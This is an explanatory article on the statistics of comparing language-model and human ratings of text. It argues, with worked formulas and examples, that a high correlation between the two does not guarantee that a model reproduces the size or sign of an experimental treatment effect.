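# Correlation between human and language-model judgments of text, and whether experimental conclusions carry over

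## Three kinds of agreement between model and human judgments

Researchers in psychology, linguistics and political science often ask people to judge how concrete a word is, how natural a sentence sounds, how believable a headline looks or how good an essay is. People usually answer on a numbered scale, and the researchers average their ratings. In recent years, many researchers have put the same questions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The models' ratings often rise and fall with the human ones, and researchers commonly cite a strong correlation as grounds for replacing human raters with a model. Testing whether an experiment would still reach the same conclusions with the model's ratings requires a different comparison.

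In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) compared human and model ratings of the accuracy of political news headlines. Participants rated the headlines from 0 to 10. Of the 522 people in the analysis, 278 saw the headlines without a credibility label, and 244 saw them with an AI-generated label on a scale from "Inaccurate" to "Accurate". For each human rating, Hoq and Weninger prompted a model with a short description of the participant (political affiliation and, where available, details such as age, gender and education), the headline, and the label if the participant had seen one. The model answered with a whole number on the same 0 to 10 scale, so each human rating had an artificial counterpart. A model that answers as a described person is called a simulated participant.

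### Ratings, correlations and effects

Suppose four headlines received the average ratings below, and all four were labeled "Accurate" in the label condition. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Headline | People, no label | People, label | Model, no label | Model, label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 4.0 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| C | 5.0 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
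| D | 7.0 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

Each figure for people is an item's mean rating: the sum of the ratings that the headline received in that condition, divided by the number of raters. A correlation coefficient measures how far two lists of such numbers rise and fall together. It runs from −1, where one list falls steadily as the other rises, through 0 to 1. Take *x* for the human mean and *y* for the model's rating of headline *i*, *m* for the average of each list, and *s* for its standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from *m*. Pearson's coefficient for *n* headlines is then

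$$r=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{x_i-m_x}{s_x}\right)\left(\frac{y_i-m_y}{s_y}\right)$$

A headline raises *r* when its two ratings are both above their respective averages or both below them. For the two columns without labels, *r* is 0.99. Spearman's coefficient applies the same formula to ranks, so only the order counts. Here it is exactly 1, because people and model put the headlines in the same order. The two coefficients can differ a good deal, since Pearson's measures closeness to a straight line. *Evaluation of surrogate measures of insulin sensitivity* (Rudvik and Månsson, 2018) plots data that are in perfect order along a curve but have a Pearson correlation of only 0.78.

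Neither coefficient requires the numbers to match. *Ten quick tips for getting the most scientific value* uses the standard example of temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, which correlate perfectly although the two readings are almost never equal.

The treatment effect is how much the manipulation changes the average outcome. Random assignment lets researchers attribute this change to the label rather than to the kind of people who saw it. In the invented ratings, the label raises people's average by half a point, from 4.5 to 5.0, and the model's average by 2 points.

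Published studies usually report an effect of this kind as a regression coefficient. A regression fits an equation to the ratings, in the simplest case

$$\text{rating}=b_0+b_1L+\text{error}$$

where *L* is 0 without a label and 1 with one. For people, *b*₀ comes out at 4.5 and *b*₁, the coefficient of interest, at 0.5. The equation adds nothing to a subtraction in a case this simple. Its use is that researchers can extend it, for example to allow for the fact that one person rated many headlines and many people rated the same headline, as the mixed-effects models in Hoq and Weninger's analysis do.

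Another extension brings in an interaction, which is a treatment effect that differs between groups or kinds of item. Suppose the study has equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, and the label raises the liberals' ratings by 0.8 points and the conservatives' by 0.2. With *C* equal to 1 for conservatives and 0 for liberals, the equation becomes

$$\text{rating}=b_0+b_1L+b_2C+b_3LC+\text{error}$$

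and *b*₁ is now 0.8, the effect on liberals. The interaction *b*₃ is −0.6, the amount by which the effect shrinks on the way from liberals to conservatives. Real readers of headlines do differ like this. In what appears to be the larger experiment behind the human ratings, with 1,000 participants and 21 headlines, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, found that the effect of ChatGPT's labels varied with political affiliation, and that liberals reacted most strongly to negative ones.

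Whether half a point is a large shift depends on how much ratings normally vary. A standardised effect size such as Cohen's *d* accounts for this by dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a single rating from its group's average. If the standard deviation is 2.5 points, *d* is 0.2 for the people in the example and 0.8 for a model with the same spread. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, though Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls these benchmarks arbitrary. Comparing *d* between people and models can mislead if their ratings vary by different amounts. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, list several studies in which model answers varied less than human ones. If the spread is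 half as large, the same half-point shift gives a *d* of 0.4 instead of 0.2.

Hoq and Weninger measure the label's effect with partial eta squared, which is the variation due to the label as a share of that variation plus the leftover error. Partial eta squared does not show the direction of an effect, so it can be the same for two sets of ratings even if the label raises ratings in one and lowers them in the other. The average ratings therefore need to be reported with it.

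Researchers by convention call a result statistically significant when its *p* value is below 0.05. The *p* value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the label had no effect. It depends on the number of ratings as well as on the effect, so it is a poor guide to the effect's size. An effect of *d* = 0.2 is far from significant with 50 people in each group and clearly significant with 500, if each person gives one rating. *Beyond the p Value Dichotomy*, a review of the criticism of *p* values, gives the two usual warnings that *p* does not measure magnitude and that "not significant" does not mean "no effect". Researchers can simulate as many participants as they like, so even a trivial difference can reach significance.

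A confidence interval is more informative because it gives a range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. In a made-up example from Lakens's primer, ten people give one film an average of 8.7 out of 10, and ten others give a second film 7.7. The difference is significant (*p* = 0.022), but the 95% interval for *d* runs from 0.16, which is less than a small effect, to 2.06, which is a very large one.

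### What each kind of agreement compares

Hoq and Weninger distinguish three findings that much of the literature conflates. They write that correlational convergence and directional replication are often observed, but that it remains uncertain whether experimental inferences hold under identical statistical models.

Correlational convergence means that model and human judgments rise and fall together across items. The test compares the mean human rating of each headline with the model's rating of the same headline, and it need not take the experimental conditions into account. Convergence fails if the correlation is near zero or negative, but not if the model simply rates every headline two points too high, because a constant difference doesn't change the correlation. A stricter standard also counts it as a failure if the model tracks the human average less well than a typical person does.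 *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) measures a typical rater's agreement by leaving out one human rater at a time, and also estimates the highest correlation that the noise in the human averages permits.

The word "correlation" can also refer to agreement between effect sizes. Hullman and colleagues describe projects that correlate the size of the human effect with the size of the model's effect across many experiments. A high correlation of this kind is evidence about effects and should not be confused with a high correlation between ratings of items.

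Directional replication checks whether an effect found in people has the same sign in the model. If a label raised people's ratings, it should also raise the model's. A reversed sign is a failure, and in stricter versions so is an effect with the right sign that isn't statistically significant. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), for instance, counts a laboratory experiment in operations management as replicated only if the model reproduces the results of both of the experiment's hypothesis tests, at a significance threshold of 0.01 instead of the usual 0.05. Matching the sign alone is a weak test, because random guessing would succeed half the time. It is even weaker for small effects. In *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility*, Heyard, Pawel and colleagues (2025) report a warning from one large replication project that minor differences in procedure can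 flip the sign of a small effect.

Preservation of effects asks for more. Researchers run the same analysis, with the same regression terms and the same comparisons, once on the human data and once on the model data, and lay the results side by side. Hoq and Weninger count discrepancies in an effect's direction, its magnitude or its variation between groups as failures. It helps to grade the result:

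- **Same sign.** The label moves ratings in the same direction in both sets of data.
- **Same significance.** Both analyses find a significant effect or neither does. A model that produces a clear effect where people show none fails here, an error that a tally of successful replications can miss if it includes only effects found in people.
- **Compatible size.** The two effects differ by no more than their uncertainty allows.
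- **Same interactions.** The effect grows, shrinks or reverses across groups and kinds of item as it does in people.

A result can meet one of these grades without meeting those below it. *An open investigation of the reproducibility of cancer biology research* gives the example of a repeat study with *p* = 0.06, which misses the significance threshold although its effect may be statistically indistinguishable from the original one. Compatible size, by contrast, can be too easy to meet, since very noisy data are compatible with almost any effect. Some replication projects check whether the new effect's confidence interval contains the original effect. Others, as Heyard and colleagues explain, use a prediction interval, which allows for sampling error in both studies. Neither check means much unless the interval is narrow enough to exclude a difference that would matter.

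Whether a finding counts as replicated can depend on the criterion, even when both studies use human participants. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tested 274 published claims from 164 papers again with new human data. When the criterion was a significant result in the original pattern, 49.3% of the papers replicated. Across 13 criteria, the rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, and was lowest when the replication's confidence interval had to contain the original effect. Lakens (2026), in *There are 13 ways to analyse a replication study*, objects to offering so many criteria and argues that two checks follow from what scientists claim, namely whether the test gives the same decision and whether the effect has a similar magnitude. Because many published effects fail to replicate in people, a model's failure to reproduce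 one may reflect a problem with the published effect. This is a reason to compare models with well-powered human data and not only with published claims.

Agreement on the four invented headlines is mixed. Convergence is almost perfect, and the label's effect has the right sign. But if the model's ratings rise by 2 points for both liberals and conservatives, the effect is four times too large and the political difference disappears. A researcher with only the model's ratings would conclude that the label has a large effect that is the same for both groups. Li and Ji (2026) argue more generally, in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, that simulated participants' responses and treatment effects are distinct targets of estimation, and that evidence for one does not establish the other. A high correlation can hide an error in a treatment effect because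 the effect is a shift in ratings, and correlation ignores shifts and stretches of the scale.

### Three roles for a model's judgment

How much agreement a study needs depends on what the model does in it. Headlines can again serve for all of the roles.

A model can rate the materials before the study begins. A researcher who wants moderately plausible headlines could have a model rate a few hundred candidates and discard the most and least plausible; the participants are still people. Linguists do something similar with norms, which are published average human ratings of words or sentences on a property such as familiarity. Models are useful here mostly because of the number of ratings needed. Collecting 25 ratings for each of 10,000 words takes 250,000 human judgments, and each new language or property needs a new set. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a related use, in which researchers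 give draft survey questions to simulated participants and read the models' reasoning for signs that different demographic groups would understand a question differently.

The model's second job is to score what human participants write or say, in place of human graders. Participants might explain in a sentence why they doubt a headline, and the model would score how sceptical each explanation is. Trained graders are slow and expensive, and many studies produce more text than a small team can read. In *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026), a model's scores for how clinicians communicate correlated at 0.76 with the consensus of the human raters. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) replaced one human rater of student answers with a model and reported that agreement rose on 91 of 103 criteria. That count is lenient because it includes any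 criterion where agreement rose in at least one of many combinations of model, prompt and replaced rater. Both results concern agreement about texts. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment with a more and a less flattering chatbot, correlates the model's ratings of the conversations with human ratings and also estimates the treatment effect separately on each set.

In Hoq and Weninger's study, the model replaces the participants. They make the usual case that human experiments are costly, slow to scale and limited by recruitment and fatigue, whereas a model can produce many answers at once for almost nothing. The saving is modest for an experiment of this size. The 522 participants each received two dollars for about fifteen minutes, a total of just over a thousand dollars before platform fees and staff time. The saving grows quickly with the number of conditions. Hullman and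 colleagues also cite proposals where money is not the obstacle, such as simulating elites and small minorities who are hard to recruit, or fielding questionnaires longer than people will tolerate. In those uses there may be no human ratings to compare with the model's, in which case nobody can check even the sign of an effect.

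## Studies that correlate model ratings with human ratings

Much of the evidence that model ratings correlate with human ratings comes from psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. Psycholinguists have already published human ratings, called norms, for tens of thousands of words, so a researcher can compare a model with people without recruiting participants. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure.

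### The norming design

Researchers start with human norms, such as concreteness ratings from 1 (very abstract) to 5 (very concrete). They then give the model the participants' instructions, often shortened. In their prompt for concreteness, Conde and colleagues explain the two ends of the scale, give three example words for each (*bat*, *frangipane* and *blackbird* for 5) and ask for only a number. They send each word in a separate request because earlier words in a conversation can influence later answers. To check for this, they suggest submitting the same list in two different orders. If the two sets of ratings correlate below 0.96, the answers probably depend on one another, or the ratings hardly vary.

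A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, so the researcher has to decide what counts as its rating. It can be the most probable number, or the average of all the numbers on the scale, weighted by their probabilities. Martínez, Molero and colleagues (2024), in *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions*, preferred the weighted average when they collected ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For the phrase "shoot a film", the model gave a probability of 0.646 to a rating of 4 and 0.346 to a rating of 3. Including the small probability left for other ratings, the weighted average is about 3.65.

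Finally, the researcher correlates the model's ratings with the norms across all the items and compares the result with human agreement. Human agreement can be measured by correlating one person's ratings with the average of the others, or by correlating a second panel's averages with the norms. A second panel is much harder to match, because averaging removes most of the differences between individuals. Conde and colleagues treat human agreement as the threshold for humanlike performance. They argue that if a model agrees with people as well as people agree with each other, replacing one person's rating with the model's would barely change an item's average.

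Leakage can inflate these correlations. Published human ratings are on the internet, and a model trained on them may do well on those words and worse on new ones. Conde and colleagues therefore advise researchers to check the model's ratings for some words that have no published ratings, and they do not recommend publishing model-generated ratings that nobody has validated against human ones. In their case study of English word familiarity, model and human ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.8, which rose to 0.9 after the model was fine-tuned on a sample of human ratings.

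### Why a model can beat a typical rater

In some norming studies, the model's ratings agreed with the human average better than a typical participant's did. Trott (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*, measured the "number needed to beat", which is the smallest group of people whose average ratings correlate with the published norms significantly better than the ratings of GPT-4, a model from 2023. The GPT-4 ratings came from Trott's earlier study of English datasets. For four of these datasets, Trott recruited new participants to rate the same items and excluded careless ones, which left 94 to 181 people per dataset. Each rated one list of about 50 to 84 items. Trott then averaged the ratings of one, two, three or more people and correlated each average with the published norms.

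| Judgment | GPT-4 | One person, on average | People needed to beat GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How related two uses of a word are | 0.80 | 0.78 | 2 |
| How concrete a word is in context | 0.80 | 0.67 | 3 |
| How much a word sounds like its meaning | 0.60 | 0.37 | 5 or 8, depending on the test |
| How positive a word is in context (valence) | 0.75 | 0.55 | 11 |

These are Spearman correlations, and the results depend on the coefficient used. With Pearson correlations, no group of participants did better than GPT-4 on valence, but GPT-4 did no better than one person on relatedness.

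A short calculation explains how a model can outdo a person. Let *t* be the average rating that a very large number of people would give an item. One person's rating is *t* plus a personal deviation, and the model's rating is *t* plus an error. Write σ² for variance, with the subscripts *t*, *d* and *e* for the item averages, the personal deviations and the model's errors. If people deviate independently of one another, and neither deviations nor errors are related to *t*, the correlations with *t* are

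$$r_{k\ \text{people}}=\frac{\sigma_t}{\sqrt{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_d^2/k}}\qquad\qquad r_{\text{model}}=\frac{\sigma_t}{\sqrt{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2}}$$

The model beats one person whenever its errors vary less than one person's deviations do, which is easier when individuals differ a lot in their judgments. With a correlation of 0.67 for one person's concreteness ratings, the formula gives 0.79 for two people and 0.84 for three, so three people should be enough to beat GPT-4's 0.80, as Trott found. For valence, the formula gives three or four people, but Trott found that it took 11. Trott attributes irregularities in the valence results to differences between the lists and to the uneven number of people who rated each list, so 11 is best treated as a rough figure.

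Trott attributes GPT-4's advantage to its learning from text by an enormous number of people, which may make its answers resemble an average. But the crowd it resembled was small, at 2 to 11 people, and Trott adds that *which* people a model resembles matters as much as how many.

The formula also shows that repeating a question to a model doesn't remove its errors, whereas people's deviations shrink as the group grows because one person's high rating offsets another's low one. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download) rate over 100,000 words on 14 properties, five times each. On average, 16.9% of the variance in the ratings was specific to a particular model's rating of a particular word and persisted across repetitions. Averaging five answers from a model raised its correlation with human norms by only 0.03 over a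 single answer.

Averaging ratings from different models can help more, since the models make different errors. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) compares model and human ratings for 64 generic sentences, which attribute a feature to a whole category. For ratings of how common the feature is, correlations with the human means ranged from 0.38 to 0.85 for single models and from 0.79 to 0.87 for averages over groups of models. This averaging also would not remove an error that all the models share.

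Comparing a model's agreement with human agreement can also make the model look better than it is. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined a dataset in which five people had judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Across all items, alpha was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between Claude 3 Sonnet and the human majority. The model's apparent advantage came from contested items. Where fewer than four of the five people gave the same label, alpha was 0.04 among the people and 0.37 between the model and the majority. On the 58% of items where all five people agreed, the model's agreement with them was only 0.83.

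Part of that last gap is an artefact, because Elangovan and colleagues chose those items for the perfect agreement among their five human raters, and a sixth would sometimes have disagreed. Even so, the model disagreed with all five on 11% of the items, which the overall figure doesn't show.

### How much agreement varies

Published correlations range from about zero to 0.95, which Dillion and colleagues reported for moral scenarios in 2023. Correlations for ratings of word meaning tend to be near the top of this range. In 2024, Martínez and colleagues compared GPT-4o's concreteness ratings with human norms for 62,889 multi-word expressions and found a Pearson correlation of 0.81. They considered this close to the maximum, since the human norms had a reliability of 0.84. Reliability usually means the correlation expected with a second panel of the same size, so GPT-4o did almost as well as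 another panel would. But a second panel's ratings are noisy too, and ratings without any noise could reach a correlation of about 0.92, the square root of 0.84.

The same study shows how much the result can depend on the human ratings. For valence, three sets of human ratings of single words correlated with each other at 0.86 to 0.92, and GPT-4o correlated with them at 0.87 to 0.93. For arousal, or how exciting a word is, the human sets correlated with each other at only 0.54 to 0.68. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.56 with one of them and 0.81 with another, so a researcher with only one set could have judged the model quite differently depending on which set it was.

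Other models' ratings of words correlate less strongly with human ratings. The ten models in Kriegmair and Wulff's study had average correlations with human norms between 0.48 and 0.67.

Agreement about whole texts varies even more. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) assembled JUDGE-BENCH, 20 datasets with more than 70,000 human-judged items, and tested 11 now-dated models on it. On graded judgments, GPT-4o's average Spearman correlation with humans was 0.50. The correlation was 0.82 for step-by-step solutions to arithmetic problems, but only 0.17 for one set of Chinese-to-English translations. For labels, they used Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o scored 0.84 on one test of whether answers follow instructions and −0.24 on one set of safety judgments.

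Human disagreement doesn't fully account for this spread. On recipes, GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the combined human ratings, higher than the 0.65 for single human raters. On one set of chatbot dialogues, its correlation was 0.22, compared with 0.61 for single raters. All the models agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues also caution that people and models can agree because they share a bias, so a high correlation doesn't always mean that either's ratings are valid.

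Newer studies still find that correlations between model and human ratings differ widely by the property rated. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), seven models rated news summaries that are also part of JUDGE-BENCH. Their ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.55 to 0.75 for factual consistency and 0.40 to 0.54 for relevance. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports no correlation above 0.4 between model and human ratings of summaries of public opinion.

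Model ratings correlate least with human norms that measure behavior rather than opinion. In *To Words and Beyond*, Clark, Arriaga and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini and two open-weight models how memorable 2,500 sentences were. The human scores came from an experiment in which participants saw a stream of sentences and had to notice repeats. The models' estimates were essentially uncorrelated with these scores. People are also poor judges of memorability, and their ratings correlate at only 0.24 with the measured scores. After fine-tuning on 625 sentences, the models' estimates for the rest explained 45% to 49% of the variance (a correlation of about 0.7), compared with 32% for a regression on simple features such as word frequency and how distinctive the sentence's meaning is.

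Without fine-tuning, the models' estimates of reading time explained 27% of the variance in how long readers' eyes rested on a word, but only 2% to 5% of the variance in how long readers took to press a key to reveal the next word. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o mini's figure for eye movements to 57% and made the other two models worse. A model's success with one kind of norm is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed with another, even when both concern the same sort of sentence.

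### What the coefficient is made of

A correlation depends partly on how much the items differ. Martínez and colleagues included 486 common idioms, such as "sit on the fence", in their study, and GPT-4o's correlation for these was 0.56 instead of 0.81. They attribute part of the drop to the idioms' narrow range, since most are abstract. By the formula above, if the standard deviation of the item averages halves and the model's errors stay the same size, a correlation of 0.81 falls to 0.57.

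*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports correlations of 0.14 to 0.60 between human and model ratings of 300 chatbot responses, depending on the trait. It notes that the responses were deliberately chosen to widen the range of scores, which raises agreement.

Easy differences between groups of items can account for most of a correlation coefficient. Suppose people give three absurd headlines average ratings of 1, 2 and 3, and three plausible ones 7, 8 and 9. A model rates the absurd ones 3, 2 and 1 and the plausible ones 9, 8 and 7. The correlation over all six headlines is 0.86, even though the model reverses the human order within each group.

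Before language models became common raters, machine translation researchers found that the correlation between automatic scores and human judgments can depend on which systems are compared. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) reports that the correlation was as high as 0.9 across all the translation systems in a competition, but dropped markedly among the best few and was sometimes negative among the top four. One remedy, which *Ties Matter* (2023) distinguishes from pooling all the scores, is to compute the correlation separately among translations of the same sentence and average the results.

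*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) tests such methods with scorers that see only the original sentence, not the translation. These scorers give every translation of a sentence the same score, so they cannot distinguish good translations from bad ones. Any pooled correlation they achieve must come from differences between the original sentences. Experiments often also depend on comparing versions of the same item, such as a headline with and without a label.

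Averaging human ratings also removes information about how people differ. For *Using LLMs for experimental stimulus pretests in linguistics* (2025), Lang, Kretzschmar and Hansen asked 132 people and three models whether each of 116 German noun phrases suggests a man, a woman or neither. Each phrase received 33 labels from people and 33 from each model. By majority vote, people assigned 39 phrases to men, 11 to women and 65 to neither, with one tie. GPT-4o's counts were similar, at 31, 16 and 69, while the smallest model assigned 111 phrases to men.

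Individual labels varied less across model runs than across people. People were unanimous on only two phrases, whereas the models gave most phrases the same label in all 33 runs. When asked how strong the association was, people used the whole scale from 1 to 5, but the models rarely chose low values. Some of this uniformity comes from the chosen setting, which makes a model nearly always return its most probable answer, so 33 runs are closer to one respondent than to 33. Lang and colleagues still think models can help select items, but they advise against relying on the labels for power analysis, the calculation of how many participants a study needs, because that number depends on how much people vary.

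Ahn, Mao and Lee (*Item-Mean Surrogates*, 2026) measured how much of the variation between people's answers to the same question simulated participants capture. They split each person's answer into the item mean, which is the average human answer to that question, and the person's deviation from it. In their main comparison, GPT-4.1 received detailed descriptions of 1,728 people and predicted their answers to 133 questions. The model's average answers correlated with the human averages at 0.77. After subtracting the human item mean from both sets of answers, they found that the predictions explained 4.4% of the variance in the deviations. Across four datasets, with different models, this figure ranged from 1.8% to 10.8%.

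Random noise cannot explain most of this failure. In one dataset, people answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variance in their deviations was stable, but the model's predictions explained only 5.3%. A simpler rule, which predicts that everyone will give the average of other people's answers to the question, was more accurate than the model in all four datasets. This rule needs human answers, so it can't replace a model where there are none, but it shows that a prediction can be accurate without any information about the person.

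Many applications need only item means. But a difference between liberals' and conservatives' reactions to a credibility label depends on how individual ratings deviate from those means, averaged over each group. A model might get these group averages right even if it mispredicts individuals, but a correlation between item means is not evidence that it does. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that applied such model predictions and found that 35 had checked nothing beyond item means.

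### From ranking items to drawing conclusions

A high correlation in a norming study is good evidence that a model can put similar items in roughly the human order. This may be enough for someone who needs 50 very concrete words and 50 very abstract ones, since an error rarely moves a word from one end of the scale to the other. But people and the model rate each item in only one form, so the study has no manipulation and therefore no treatment effect to compare.

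Some researchers draw conclusions about experiments from correlations. In *Using AI to Replicate Human Experimental Results*, Illán Castillo and Valenzuela (2025) repeated four small studies of motion verbs in phrases about time, such as "the hours crawled by". They gave ChatGPT the same instructions as the human participants, though they call the model o1 in their methods section and GPT-4 in their results. In the first study, which used 15 sentences and nine rating questions, the model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings. In the second, which used ratings of how positive 20 sentences sound, the correlation was 0.96. In the other two studies, people chose between two verbs or two emojis, and the model always picked the option that most people had picked. The model's stated confidence in an emoji correlated at 0.69 with the share of people who chose it. Illán Castillo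 and Valenzuela conclude that the model alone would have led them to the same findings, and that models allow larger studies "without compromising interpretive validity".

Their best support is the second study, mainly because it includes a manipulation and not because of the 0.96 correlation. Each of its ten verbs appeared once in a literal sentence and once in a sentence about time. People rated slow verbs 0.95 points lower in the sentences about time, and the model rated them 0.86 points lower. Both rated fast verbs higher in the sentences about time. The model thus reproduced the direction of the human effect and its approximate size, although only three of the ten verbs were fast. The model also rated slow verbs in literal sentences 1.4 points lower than people did on a nine-point scale, a gap that the correlation does not reflect.

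In the first study, Illán Castillo and Valenzuela report no statistically significant differences between human and model ratings, but this does not establish that the two agree. For "Our dinner together raced by", the human and model ratings of whether something was about to happen differed by 3.9 points on a seven-point scale.

They then ask what would happen with 200 sentences instead of 15. In their view, the results would either be the same, which would strengthen the original conclusions, or reveal new patterns to examine. But the model's ratings of the new sentences could also differ from the ratings people would give, as they did for *race*, and nobody would notice without human ratings of those sentences.

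## Why a high correlation does not fix the size or sign of an effect

An experiment compares average ratings between conditions, so its conclusion depends on whether the model's errors differ between those conditions. Write *y* for the human rating of an item and

$$\hat{y}=y+e$$

for the model's rating. The error *e* is positive if the model rates the item higher than people do. Large errors can leave a treatment effect intact and small ones can reverse it, and the correlation between the two sets of ratings is a poor guide to which has happened.

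### How error enters a treatment effect

Let *Z* be 1 for treated items and 0 for control items, and let E[*y* | *Z* = 1] be the average human rating of the treated items. In each condition, the model's average is the human average plus the average error. Subtracting one condition from the other gives

$$E[\hat{y}\mid Z=1]-E[\hat{y}\mid Z=0]=\underbrace{E[y\mid Z=1]-E[y\mid Z=0]}_{\text{human effect}}+\underbrace{E[e\mid Z=1]-E[e\mid Z=0]}_{\text{bias}}$$

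Even a large error cancels out of the estimated effect if its average is the same in both conditions. A model that rates every headline 2 points too high still gets the effect of a credibility label exactly right. With differential error, the average error differs between the conditions, and the full difference is added to the effect. In the first section's table of four invented headlines, the model rates the unlabeled headlines 0.5 points too low on average and the labeled ones 1 point too high. This difference of 1.5 points, added to the human effect of 0.5, gives the model's effect of 2.

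The result is the same in a regression. The slope in a simple regression of ratings on *Z* is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of *Z*, and the covariance with a sum is the sum of the covariances:

$$\hat{b}_1=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Z,\,y+e)}{\mathrm{Var}(Z)}=b_1+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Z,e)}{\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If a share *p* of the items is treated, Cov(*Z*, *e*) equals *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference in average error between treated and untreated items, and Var(*Z*) equals *p*(1 − *p*), so the last term is again that difference. Hullman and colleagues use the formula to show that a model can be right on average and still give the wrong slope. In their example, the model's scores are too high by δ/2 for one half of the simulated participants and too low by δ/2 for the other half, so the average error is zero but the slope is off by δ.

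In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) give the general result for regressions with several explanatory variables. The bias in the coefficients equals the coefficients from regressing the model's errors on the same variables. They trace this result to work on measurement error from the 1990s.

Differential error arises easily when the conditions differ in something that affects the model's ratings. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), people and a model scored feedback written by teaching assistants and by a model. Compared with the human raters, the model rater scored the teaching assistants' feedback lower and the model-written feedback higher. Using this model as the judge therefore biases any comparison of the two sources toward the model-written feedback. Psychometricians call this kind of bias "differential rater functioning" and have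 tests for it. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies these tests to model ratings of hate speech, checking whether the ratings depend on question order or on the group a comment targets.

A related problem arises when the model supplies the explanatory variable instead of the outcome. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) compared the pay of remote and other jobs in LinkedIn postings, using a model to label the remote ones. The model tended to miss the better-paid remote jobs. It passed a check of precision, the share of postings labeled remote that really are remote, because precision does not count the remote jobs a model misses. But the estimated pay gap was nearly 40% too small, and collecting more postings would not have corrected it.

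None of these formulas requires the human rating to be right. In a study of how believable people find a headline, any departure from human ratings is an error by definition, because those ratings are what is being studied. But if people and models are both applying a codebook to texts, the human label is just another measurement. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 models and three trained human coders. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the coders about as often as the coders agreed with one another, and the models disagreed among themselves mostly on texts that also divided the coders. In such tasks, a gap between the human and model effects may come from ambiguous texts rather than a fault in the model. But an overall agreement rate is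 no better than a correlation at detecting differential error. If ambiguous texts are more common in one condition, and the model resolves them differently from people, human and model labels will still give different estimates of the effect.

### A correlation of 0.96 with the wrong sign

Suppose half the items in a large experiment are treated. Within each half, the human ratings have a standard deviation of 2. The treatment raises the average human rating by 0.4, a small effect by the usual benchmarks (*d* = 0.2). The model's ratings equal the human ratings plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, but the model also rates the treated items 0.6 points too low. The model's ratings therefore show a treatment effect of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and a researcher with only those ratings would conclude that the treatment lowers ratings.

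The correlation follows from splitting each variance into a part within the two halves and a part between them. With equal halves, a difference of *D* between the two averages adds *D*²/4 to the variance. The covariance gains a quarter of the product of the two variables' differences.

- The variance of the human ratings is 4 + 0.4²/4 = 4.04.
- The variance of the model's ratings is 4 + 0.5² + (−0.2)²/4 = 4.26.
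- Their covariance is 4 + (0.4 × −0.2)/4 = 3.98.

$$r=\frac{3.98}{\sqrt{4.04\times 4.26}}\approx 0.96$$

The treatment accounts for 0.04 of the 4.04 variance in human judgments, or about 1%. The rest comes from differences between items in the same condition, which the model reproduces almost perfectly. Without the 0.6-point error that reverses the finding, the correlation would be 0.97, which is only about 0.01 higher.

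| Standard deviation of the noise | Extra error on treated items | Model's effect (human effect +0.4) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.4 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | +0.4 | +0.8 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0 | +0.4 | 0.45 |

The first three rows have the same correlation to two decimal places, although one model gets the effect right, one doubles it and one misses it entirely. This can happen because a correlation is an aggregate measure, so it can hide a systematic error (Yang and Wang, 2026, *Benchmark Illusion*).

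Norming studies get high correlations partly because their items vary widely, whereas experimenters usually try to hold everything constant except the manipulation. Comparing the same headline with and without a label cancels out the headline's own plausibility, but differences in plausibility between headlines still account for most of the correlation. Correlating the changes in human and model ratings headline by headline would remove that contribution, but the coefficient still would not reflect any error shared by all the model's changes, which is the bias in its estimate of the label's average effect.

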